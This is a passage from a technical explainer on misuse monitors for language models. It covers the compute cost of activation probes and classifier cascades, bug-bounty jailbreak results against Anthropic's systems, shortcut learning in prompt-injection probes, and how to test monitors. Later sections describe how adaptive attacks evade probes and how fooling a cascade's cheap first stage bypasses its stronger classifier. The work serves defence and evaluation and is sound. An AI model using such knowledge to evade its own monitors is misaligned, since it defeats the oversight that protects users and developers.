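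The formula assumes that escalated conversations are of average length. If they are twice as long, the total rises from 1.5% to about 2.9%. The cost also depends on how often the classifier rereads the same text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) prices a language-model monitor by the tokens it reads and writes over all its checks:

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × samples per check × tokens written per sample

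For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a response of 800, a classifier that reads everything once processes 1,800 tokens. If it starts again from the beginning after every 40 response tokens, it makes 20 checks and processes 28,400 tokens, about 16 times as many. It can avoid most of this repeated processing by storing its computations on the text it has already read. Generating text can also use a lot of compute. According to the benchmark, monitors that reason in writing before giving a score produce 10 to 100 times as much output, and several of the tested monitors averaged five samples for each score.

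### Checking the cost of a probe

A basic probe that reads all L layers, with d numbers in each activation, needs about 2 × L × d arithmetic operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues applied this formula to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, with L = 46 and d = 4,096, which gave the estimate of 377,000 operations mentioned earlier.

Those dimensions are wrong. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists 62 layers and activations of 5,376 numbers for the model, so the correct result is about 667,000 operations. The incorrect layer count may come from the previous generation, since a configuration file for Gemma 2 27B on Hugging Face lists 46 layers.

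The correction increases the probe's compute by 77%, but the total is still very small. A separate four-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion operations per token, 12,000 times as many as the probe. By the same approximation, Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds roughly 0.001%. The 0.1% in the worked example is therefore probably far too high for a basic probe, although this estimate counts only arithmetic, not the work of moving activations to wherever the probe runs.

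### Stopping before the response or at token 40

A cascade can escalate a conversation at the end of the prompt or while the model is writing. The next table compares stopping an 800-token response before the first token with stopping it at token 40.

| | Before the response | At token 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding saved | 800 tokens | 760 tokens |
| Text released if the service streams freely | None | 40 tokens, or about 30 words |
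| Text the monitor can use | The prompt | The prompt and 40 tokens |
| Attacks it is likely to miss | Those that only the response reveals | Those that become recognizable after token 40 |
| Effect of a false alarm | The user gets no answer | The user loses an answer after starting to read it |

Stopping a response before the first token saves only slightly more compute than stopping it at token 40. Suppose a service writes a million 800-token responses and stops 500 of them. Stopping them all before the first token saves 400,000 tokens, and stopping them all at token 40 saves 380,000. The difference is 20,000 tokens out of 800 million, or 0.0025%. This is negligible next to the 1.5% that the cascade adds, so a builder should choose between the two stopping points based on errors and how much text is released.

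A service can also run both checks. Suppose a prompt check catches 70 of 100 attacks, and a response check catches 20 of the remaining 30 by token 40. The service then releases no tokens for 70 attacks and at most 40 tokens for another 20, and it misses the last ten. But the false alarms from the two checks add up, so a builder with a total false-alarm limit of 0.1% might have to hold each check to about 0.05%, which would lower the recall of both.

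Escalation takes time. If the classifier needs 0.3 seconds and the model writes 50 tokens per second, an escalation at token 40 leads to a decision at token 55. The service can pause delivery during those 0.3 seconds, which delays only the escalated conversations. It could also hold back the beginning of a response when the prompt looks suspicious, while streaming all other responses normally. That would prevent the release of early harmful text without making most users wait.

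### From separate checks to an exchange classifier

The most detailed public evidence about combining checks comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who built and attacked four systems. In the oldest, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5 read the prompt, and a separate, smaller model read only the response as it streamed.

This design's weakness is that an attacker can split the evidence between the prompt and the response, so that neither looks harmful on its own. Such disguises usually make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. Because the drop in accuracy varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce it less.

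Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt. It reads the prompt and then checks the response in batches of tokens while the model writes. Some attacks that were hard to recognize in the prompt became recognizable once the model began to answer. The researchers used the existing Haiku prompt classifier for this without training it specifically for exchanges. It used 50% more compute than the separate checks, mainly because a Haiku-sized model also had to process the responses.

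### Adding a cheaper first stage

To use less compute, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from the two text classifiers they also compared with the Sonnet 4 probe. The extra-small classifier read all traffic, and the small one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the exchanges the first one flagged. Their final system replaced the extra-small classifier with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model being protected.

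The table gives compute relative to the separate checks, which are set at 100.

| System | Relative compute | Traffic escalated | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | No second stage | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | No second stage | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | About 10% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | About 5.5% | 0.050% |

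The compute formula explains the last two rows well. In the text cascade, the extra-small classifier used 77% of the compute, or about 21.4 of the 27.8. Haiku 4.5 used the other 6.4 to read 10% of the traffic, so reading all of it would take 64. With a probe in front, Haiku reads 5.5% of the traffic, which takes 5.5% of 64, or 3.5. Most of the saving therefore came from removing the extra-small classifier, and the rest from escalating about half as much traffic.

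A large part of the earlier drop from 150 to 27.8 came from a newer model and more efficient software, rather than from using two stages. Even without a cascade, the newer classifier's figure would have been 64 by this calculation, or 50 based on the threefold saving that Cunningham and colleagues credit it with.

Anthropic says the probe cascade would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is consistent with the table, because the original published system added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. On a smaller model such as Sonnet, the same second-stage classifier would make up a larger share of total compute.

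The probe runs throughout the response. If its score passes a threshold, Haiku 4.5 judges the exchange, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe therefore affects both whether the classifier reads the exchange and how much evidence the classifier must supply for a refusal.

Out of a million queries, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. Refusing every query the probe escalated would block 110 times as many. These figures come from a month-long shadow deployment that began in December 2025, in which the system ran on real traffic but did not act on its verdicts.

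Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% for the separate classifiers in the table, and the two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues measured the systems at different times, so differences in traffic could account for some of these differences. The paper's rate counts all refused queries, while Anthropic's summary applies it to harmless ones. If some of the refused queries were real attacks, the false positive rate would be lower than 0.05%.

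### Are the later systems harder to break?

Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious failure of the protections if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Protected model | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 100,000 attempts |
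|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but it had only two failures. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 attempts would produce 4.2 failures on average. If failures are independent, the chance of two or fewer is:

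P(0, 1 or 2) = e^(−4.2) × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2² / 2) = 0.21

A result this good would therefore happen by chance about 20% of the time even if the exchange classifier were no better. The same calculation gives about 5% for the text cascade's result and 12% for the probe cascade's.

The evidence is stronger for the three later systems together, which had eight failures in 993,000 attempts. At the separate classifiers' rate, they would have had about 19. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, a difference this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in 20. All three judge the response together with the prompt, so this is moderate evidence that doing so helps.

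There is almost no evidence that the probe cascade is more robust than the text cascade. At the text cascade's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 failures on average, and almost half the time they would produce one or none. Cunningham and colleagues call the probe cascade the most robust system they tested, and it did have the lowest observed failure rate. A more cautious reading is that they cut compute by a factor of eight without a visible loss of robustness.

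Even these calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because attempts are not independent. One person may submit thousands of variations on an idea, and a single good idea can lead to several failures. The researchers also counted only attempts by users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes.

Besides their design, the first two systems differed in the model they protected and the classifier they used on the response. The exchange system used a Haiku-sized classifier, and the system with separate checks used a smaller one. The improvement could therefore come from the larger classifier as well as from the added context. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change of protected model mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

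The programme also changed for the two cascades. Four of the eight questions were replaced, participants were given sample questions with grading criteria, and rewards were increased for attacks that worked on many questions. Better guidance should make attackers more effective, so the comparison may understate how much the defences improved. The new questions could have been easier or harder to get answered than the ones they replaced, so their effect on the comparison is unclear.

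The discovery times are also hard to interpret. The probe cascade's only serious failure took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery for any other system. But the quickest discovery tends to take less time when a system has more failures, and the separate classifiers had 13. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe cascade without finding an attack that got all eight questions answered in the required detail. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the text cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

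### Two other cascade experiments

Anthropic's 2025 study, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tested cascades that read only the prompt. The first stage was one of the probes or smaller classifiers described earlier. The second stage was a classifier as large as the main model, so running it on every prompt would have doubled the compute.

The best first stages were the moving-average probe and a copy of the main model with only its last layer retrained. Either could reduce the full-size classifier's compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance.

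The probe performed better when the cascade's budget was below 5% of the main model's compute, while the retrained layer generally did better when more compute was available. At a 5% budget, a probe that uses 0.1% leaves enough compute to escalate 4.9% of harmless prompts. The retrained layer uses 4.25%, which leaves enough for only 0.75%.

At some settings, the cascade slightly outperformed the full-size classifier alone, even though the cascade didn't combine their scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors. Suppose the full-size classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, and the probe independently escalates 5%. Only 0.05% of harmless prompts would then trigger both. If the probe also escalates nearly all the attacks, the cascade loses few correct detections and avoids most false alarms. In practice, the two monitors often flag the same harmless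 prompts, so the benefit is smaller.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds in their cascade at Google DeepMind. The probe accepts a prompt if its score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the higher one. A language model judges the prompts in between. For example, with thresholds of −2 and 3, a prompt scoring 2 goes to the language model, while the probe immediately flags one scoring 4.

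The best cascade using Gemini 2.5 Flash sent it about 8% of queries and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Since the probe uses almost no compute, this cascade needs about a twelfth as much compute as running Flash on every query. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash with about a fiftieth of the compute, which would correspond to sending Flash roughly 2% of queries.

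Sending more prompts to Flash eventually increased the error, because Flash's answer then replaced the probe's on prompts where the probe was more reliable. As the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash at every budget, even though the cost estimate left out Pro's written reasoning.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The error bars overlap for most settings, and the researchers drew the final curves by trying many thresholds on the test data. They argue that this causes little bias because they varied only one parameter. The 8% escalation rate depends on their mix of test prompts, so a service with more security questions might have to escalate a larger share.

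Unlike Google DeepMind's design, the Anthropic production system never refuses on the probe's score alone, so a harmless user whose prompt looks very suspicious still gets a second check. Google DeepMind's design skips that check when the score is very high, but this saves little compute if attacks and very high scores are rare.

### What the second stage never reads

In the Anthropic designs, a stronger classifier can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its missed attacks. If the probe clears 30 of 1,000 attacks, the cascade can catch at most 970. Averaging the two scores doesn't help with those 30, because the classifier never scores them. Google DeepMind's design likewise misses any attack that scores below its lower threshold.

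Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets the weaker monitor to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence never has to get past the stronger one. A cascade that matches the full classifier on a fixed set of attacks might therefore be much easier than the full classifier to break when attackers can adapt.

A lower escalation threshold reduces the risk but uses more compute. In the example at the start of this section, raising the escalated share from 5.5% to 11% would increase the total compute overhead from about 1.5% to 2.9%. For the text cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of their known attacks. This works only to the extent that new attacks resemble the known ones.

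Continuing to read activations during the response also helps, because a streaming probe that clears an exchange at token 10 can still escalate it at token 100. A prompt-stage cascade checks the exchange only once. To evade the streaming probe, an attack has to keep its score low until the end of the harmful text. As with false alarms, the builder has to measure the share of exchanges escalated at any point in the response.

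Sending a random sample of cleared conversations to the classifier finds very little when attacks are rare. Suppose the probe clears ten attacks among a million conversations. Checking a random 1% of the cleared conversations would use about 0.24% of the main model's compute and find 0.1 attacks on average. Such a sample can reveal a sudden large increase in missed attacks, but it can't show that a low rate is acceptable.

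### What Anthropic and Google use now

Anthropic's recent documents show that it still relies on classifiers, but they give less detail than the paper. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, says that its generally released models have classifiers that run on their inputs. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 had the same safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except for one change that allowed more work on vulnerabilities in source code. For chemical and biological risks, Opus 5 had the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

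NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes Opus 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks as a cascade, in which a probe reads activations on all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. This closely resembles the system in the paper, although that system was tested on questions about weapons rather than cyberattacks.

Checks can also be stricter for some users than for others. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, reduces blocking for approved security professionals on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is one way to block harmless users less often when their work regularly resembles an attack, without lowering recall for everyone else.

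Kramár and colleagues at Google say their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyberattacks in user-facing versions of Gemini. They mention only the probes, so it's unclear whether Google also uses the cascade from the experiment.

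## Testing the monitor before relying on it

A monitor's test results predict how it will perform in a product only if the test resembles the product's traffic. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test examples isn't enough, because both parts contain the same types of attack and formats, with similar lengths. A builder can run five further tests, each exposing a different failure.

| Test | Failure it exposes | How the failure shows |
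|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack families absent from training | The monitor recognizes particular attacks | Recall is much lower than on familiar attacks |
| 2. Harmless look-alikes | The monitor reacts to subject, format or position | The false positive rate jumps, even if AUC on the usual test is high |
| 3. Long and multi-turn conversations | Harmless text dilutes the score, or extra readings add false alarms | Recall falls or false alarms rise with length |
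| 4. Responses with a marked first harmful token | The alarm comes too late, or before there is any evidence | Many alarms follow the mark, or harmless responses with the same opening also trigger alarms |
| 5. The same four tests after every model update | The probe no longer fits the model's activations | Recall or false alarms change at the old threshold |

The fourth test takes the most labelling, so it makes sense to run it only on monitors that pass the first three.

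### Attacks absent from training

The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues is a good example of how to run the first test. Its ordinary training prompts came from one Google product and its ordinary test prompts from another. Known jailbreaks, long prompts and automatically rewritten attacks appeared only in the test data.

A probe that catches most plain attacks can still miss many of them once a jailbreak is applied. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, designed two of the study's probes. They missed 9.3% and 9.7% of plain attacks, so a builder who tested only on plain attacks would have considered them equally good. When the researchers applied known jailbreaks to the same attacks, the first probe missed 42.3% and the second 11.3%.

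A builder who responds to such a failure by adding the missed attacks to the training data can no longer use them for this test. Testing the next version requires another family of attacks that was left out of its training data.

### How a probe can pass without detecting the attack

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones. When that differs from what the builder intended, it is called shortcut learning. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied it in probes for indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of the user's request.

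The experiments used six open models in AgentDojo, a simulation in which agents use tools for banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. The probe reads the last token before each of the agent's replies and should raise an alarm if the agent has just read an injection. In the standard test, the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations, before or after the agent reads the injection. The positive examples therefore also differ from the negative ones in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read.

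Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. It used no activations and none of the words in the text, but it reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that appeared in training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes reached 0.97 to 1.00. A nearly perfect result on this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects injections.

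A better test compares each attack with harmless text at the same point in the same task. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker has added instructions to the file containing the bill. One harmless version uses the original bill. Another keeps the attack's formatting but replaces the instructions with a notice about a rescheduled meeting.

In familiar applications, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes at a threshold of 0.5. Much of their score came from position and format, but they had also learned something about injections, since they still ranked attacks above clean twins with a median AUC of 0.87.

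### Retraining with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins, look-alikes and other moments from attack-free conversations to the training data, all labelled harmless. They also added attacks without the special formatting, so that formatting alone wouldn't predict the label. They changed how they fitted the probe too, so they tested the new fitting method on the old data to separate its effect from that of the new data.

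The table gives medians over the six models. "Seen" means the probe was tested on new tasks in the applications used for training. "New" means it was trained on two applications and tested on the other two.

| Result | Standard probe | New fitting method, old data | New fitting method, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen: clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Seen: look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |
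| Seen: successful attacks caught | 79% | 91% | 95% |
| New: clean twins flagged | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| New: look-alikes flagged | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| New: successful attacks caught | 80% | 69% | 82% |

The false alarm rows use the threshold of 0.5. The rows on successful attacks (those the agent fell for) use a stricter threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

The new data produced most of the reduction in false alarms. The new fitting method produced most of the improvement in catching attacks in seen applications. The choice of added harmless examples also mattered. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins reduced the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless moments from other positions reduced it only to 45%.

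However, the retrained probe missed more attacks in new applications. At the 0.5 threshold, it flagged 58% of attacks without special formatting, while the standard probe flagged 95%. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of the new application's own normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the retrained one 74%. Most clean twins score below such a strict threshold, so it hides much of the shortcut's effect. A builder who already uses a strict threshold may therefore gain less from matched negatives than the table suggests.

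All these results come from one simulation. Its attacks reuse the same bank account or email address within an application, so the probes may have partly relied on recognizing those details in seen applications.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the injected request can be as ordinary as a bank transfer. The request is an attack because someone other than the user wrote it. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and asks for help that the model should refuse. The table therefore can't be used to estimate a jailbreak monitor's error rates.

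The test method does carry over. For each jailbreak, a builder can put a harmless request into the same template. For a monitor that reads responses, the builder can use pairs of responses to the same prompt, as in the HaloGuard 2.0 test. It also helps to train a classifier only on lengths, positions and the number of turns. If its AUC is close to the monitor's, the test data are too easy.

A streaming monitor could learn to use a token's position as a shortcut. If most of the harmless responses in its training data are short refusals, nearly all the late tokens come from harmful responses. The monitor could then do well on that data by detecting how long the response is so far, and flag long harmless answers once it is in use.

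A monitor can also learn to detect subject matter instead of harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a 2026 study of combined jailbreak defences, tested a probe on an early layer. The probe separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUC of only 0.643, but separated two collections of harmless text with an AUC of 0.866. Builders can easily repeat this check with two harmless collections, on which a monitor that detects harm should have an AUC near 0.5.

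### An audit of probes and guard models

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors that judge whether a described action breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. This task differs from detecting jailbreaks, but the audit included guard models that also detect jailbreaks, such as Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. The paper's main probe compares a text's activation with the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating examples.

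The probe had an AUC of 0.952 when the text included the correct rule, and 0.955 when the rule was removed or replaced with one from an unrelated field. With only the rule and no description of the action, the AUC fell to 0.563. The probe was therefore detecting descriptions that sounded like violations, regardless of the rule.

A second test made this strategy useless. In one example, a rule allows a bank to make simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. Another rule swaps the two limits. Two scenarios describe a retail account and an institutional account, each with a balance of $2,500. Each scenario breaks one rule and complies with the other, so a detector has to read both the rule and the scenario.

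Sadhu and colleagues built 200 such sets. The guard models and the probes calibrated on other data had AUCs of about 0.50 to 0.54. A language model that had to answer with a single token did no better, with an AUC of 0.507. When the same model could reason step by step, its AUC was 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets, so the task was solvable.

Some services apply looser rules to certain users, such as approved security professionals. A probe that mainly detects the subject of the text probably can't make that distinction, even if the prompt states it. The service would need to apply the rule separately, for example by using different thresholds for different accounts.

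The audit also found that many tests were too easy. On four of seven public benchmarks, a classifier that only counted words did so well that the results couldn't show whether a probe had learned anything more. On the audit's main dataset, a direction learned from positive and negative film reviews had an average AUC of 0.914, not far below the probe's 0.952.

The probe transferred only to similar data. Sadhu and colleagues tested it on each of eleven collections of safety and compliance data after calibrating it on the other ten. The average AUC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when the calibration and test data came from the same collection. The word-counting classifier also averaged 0.728. When the researchers left out all the safety data or all the compliance data, results on the omitted type were close to guessing. Thresholds transferred even less well, with false positive rates of 77%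 to 94%.

In the audit, a probe can reuse the model's activations only if the text has passed through the monitored model and the software has kept the activations. Otherwise, the probe needs another full pass, and the claim often made that probes add no computation doesn't hold. Sadhu and colleagues' near-zero overhead also leaves out the code that extracts the activations, the memory that holds them and the time needed to move them.

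Storing activations can take substantial memory. At two bytes per number, one token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B take up about 8 kilobytes for one layer and 262 kilobytes for all 32, so keeping every layer for a 1,000-token exchange would take 262 megabytes. A probe that scores each token immediately can avoid most of this storage, but a builder should measure the whole system before assuming the probe adds no overhead.

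### Long conversations and small samples

Some probes that work on short prompts miss nearly every long attack, so the third test should cover the full range of input lengths in the product. The builder should place harmful requests at the beginning, middle and end of the inputs, and include equally long harmless conversations on the same subjects. Multi-turn tests also need harmless conversations that gradually approach a sensitive subject.

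Such conversations take time to produce, so these test sets are often small. The selected probe in the Gemini study, for example, apparently flagged 7 of 61 harmless conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 22% for the false positive rate. If none of n harmless conversations triggers an alarm, the upper 95% limit on that rate is about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a false alarm.

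### Timing against the first harmful token

The fourth test compares each alarm with the first harmful token, so the result depends on how the labeler chose that token. In *Kelp*, a language model looked for the first harmful word in each response and found it among the first ten words in only 1.25% of responses. In HaloGuard 2.0's original training data, nearly all unsafe responses were harmful from the start. The data differed, but the definitions of where harm begins probably did too, so delays measured from the two sets of labels may not be comparable.

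The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) argues that FineHarm's automatic word labels are unreliable for locating the start of harm. To label their own benchmark, SingStreamBench, the researchers split each response into sentences and judged successively longer openings to find where the response became unsafe. They checked the labels by hand. Some responses start with a long safe introduction or a disclaimer, which tests whether such text delays the alarm.

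Even careful labelling can give two reasonable answers about when an alarm should come. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes agent tasks in which an attacker splits a harmful goal into smaller requests. It marks both the first concretely harmful action and the request at which the goal becomes achievable, which is often several requests later. If these come at requests 4 and 7, an alarm at request 5 is late by the first measure and early by the second.

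To compare monitors fairly, builders should run them on the same responses. Otherwise, one monitor could look faster because the model happened to write text that was easier to flag during its test. *AERIC* lets the model write each response without interruption, then replays it to every monitor. How often a monitor runs also affects its delay. *AERIC* calls some of the text classifiers only every eight tokens, which can delay detection by up to seven tokens.

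An alarm can also come too early. For *NExT-Guard*, people marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses where it was easy to locate. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to raise alarms before that token. *NExT-Guard* interprets this as overreaction to keywords. If this is right, the Streaming Content Monitor appears fast partly because it raises alarms without good evidence.

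However, an alarm before the first harmful token could also be a correct forecast. A test with only harmful responses can't show whether it was, because every early alarm looks like a success. The builder also needs to test harmless responses that begin the same way. If the monitor flags both kinds equally often at that point, its early alarms don't help predict which responses will become harmful.

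### Repeating the tests after an update

A company may update its model by fine-tuning it or quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely to save memory and computation). *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) trained probes on two small open models, then tested the same probes after 12 kinds of update. Quantization usually made little difference, but fine-tuning often reduced accuracy. The size of the effect varied sevenfold between types of monitor, and probes for private information were the most fragile.

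Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can make its monitor worse. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), such training on a three-billion-parameter model reduced the AUC of standard probes by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

A monitor can also start missing attacks while its AUC stays the same. If an update lowers every score by 2, the ranking doesn't change, so the AUC doesn't either. But the monitor now misses every attack that used to score less than 2 above the threshold. The builder therefore has to recheck both the AUC and, on harmless traffic, the threshold.

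Repairing the probe may be easy. After several kinds of fine-tuning, Sadhu and colleagues refitted their probe with ten new labelled pairs, and its AUC was within 0.007 of its value on the original model.

### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Attackers who target a probe can defeat it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

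Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not test such attacks in their 2025 study at Anthropic, and they recommend doing so before taking its results at face value. Anthropic later had people attack its production cascade, but the cascade combines a probe with a text classifier, so those results do not apply to a probe alone.

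Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, propose making the monitor harder to predict. They choose random activation directions as a secret key, then fine-tune the model so that its activations move towards these directions when it writes harmful text and away from them otherwise. The monitor measures how closely the activations match these directions. Attackers may know how the method works, but they don't know the key.

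The table shows how often harmful responses evaded four monitors on Qwen2.5-7B, each set to a false positive rate of 1%. The same type of attack was used in two versions, one designed without considering the monitor and one adapted to a stand-in for it. The stand-in for the watermark had a different key.

| Monitor | Attack ignores the monitor | Attack adapts to a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
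| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasize the last column, where the watermark's evasion rate is less than half that of the next-best monitor. But attackers evaded the watermark more often when they ignored it. An attacker who knew this would choose that simpler attack, so 68% is the more realistic figure. The watermark still does best if attackers use the more effective attack against each monitor, but its lead over the next-best monitor shrinks from 42 percentage points to 20.

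The study also assumes that attackers never learn whether the monitor has raised an alarm. This is plausible if the company reviews alarms later, but attackers can see when a streaming monitor stops a response. The watermark's score is averaged over the complete response, so the results don't show that it can detect harm early. The fine-tuning lowered the model's results on six of seven capability benchmarks, with the largest drop, 2.2 percentage points, on a programming test.

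### A checklist for claims of early detection

| Question for the builder | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| Does the monitor detect attempts, successful attacks or harmful text? | Flagged refusals count as prevented harm |
| What does "early" refer to? | The claim gives only a layer or a percentage of the response |
| Who marked the first harmful token, and how? | Nobody checked the automatic labels |
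| What happens on harmless responses with the same opening? | The timing test includes only harmful responses |
| What is the recall before the first token and at several later points? | The claim gives only an average delay, which leaves out missed attacks |
| How many harmless conversations trigger an alarm? | The claim gives only AUC or a rate per token |
| How much text does the user have when the alarm comes? | The claim doesn't mention whether the service holds text back |
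| Which attack families were absent from training? | The test data are a random part of the training dataset |
| How well does a classifier do with only lengths and positions? | Nobody tried one |
| Did the test include look-alikes and long, multi-turn conversations? | The harmless examples are all short, ordinary chats |
| Did the test use the current model and threshold? | The model has changed since the test |
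| Has anyone attacked this monitor knowing how it works? | The test used only a fixed set of old jailbreaks |
| What does the whole system cost to run? | The estimate covers only the probe's arithmetic |
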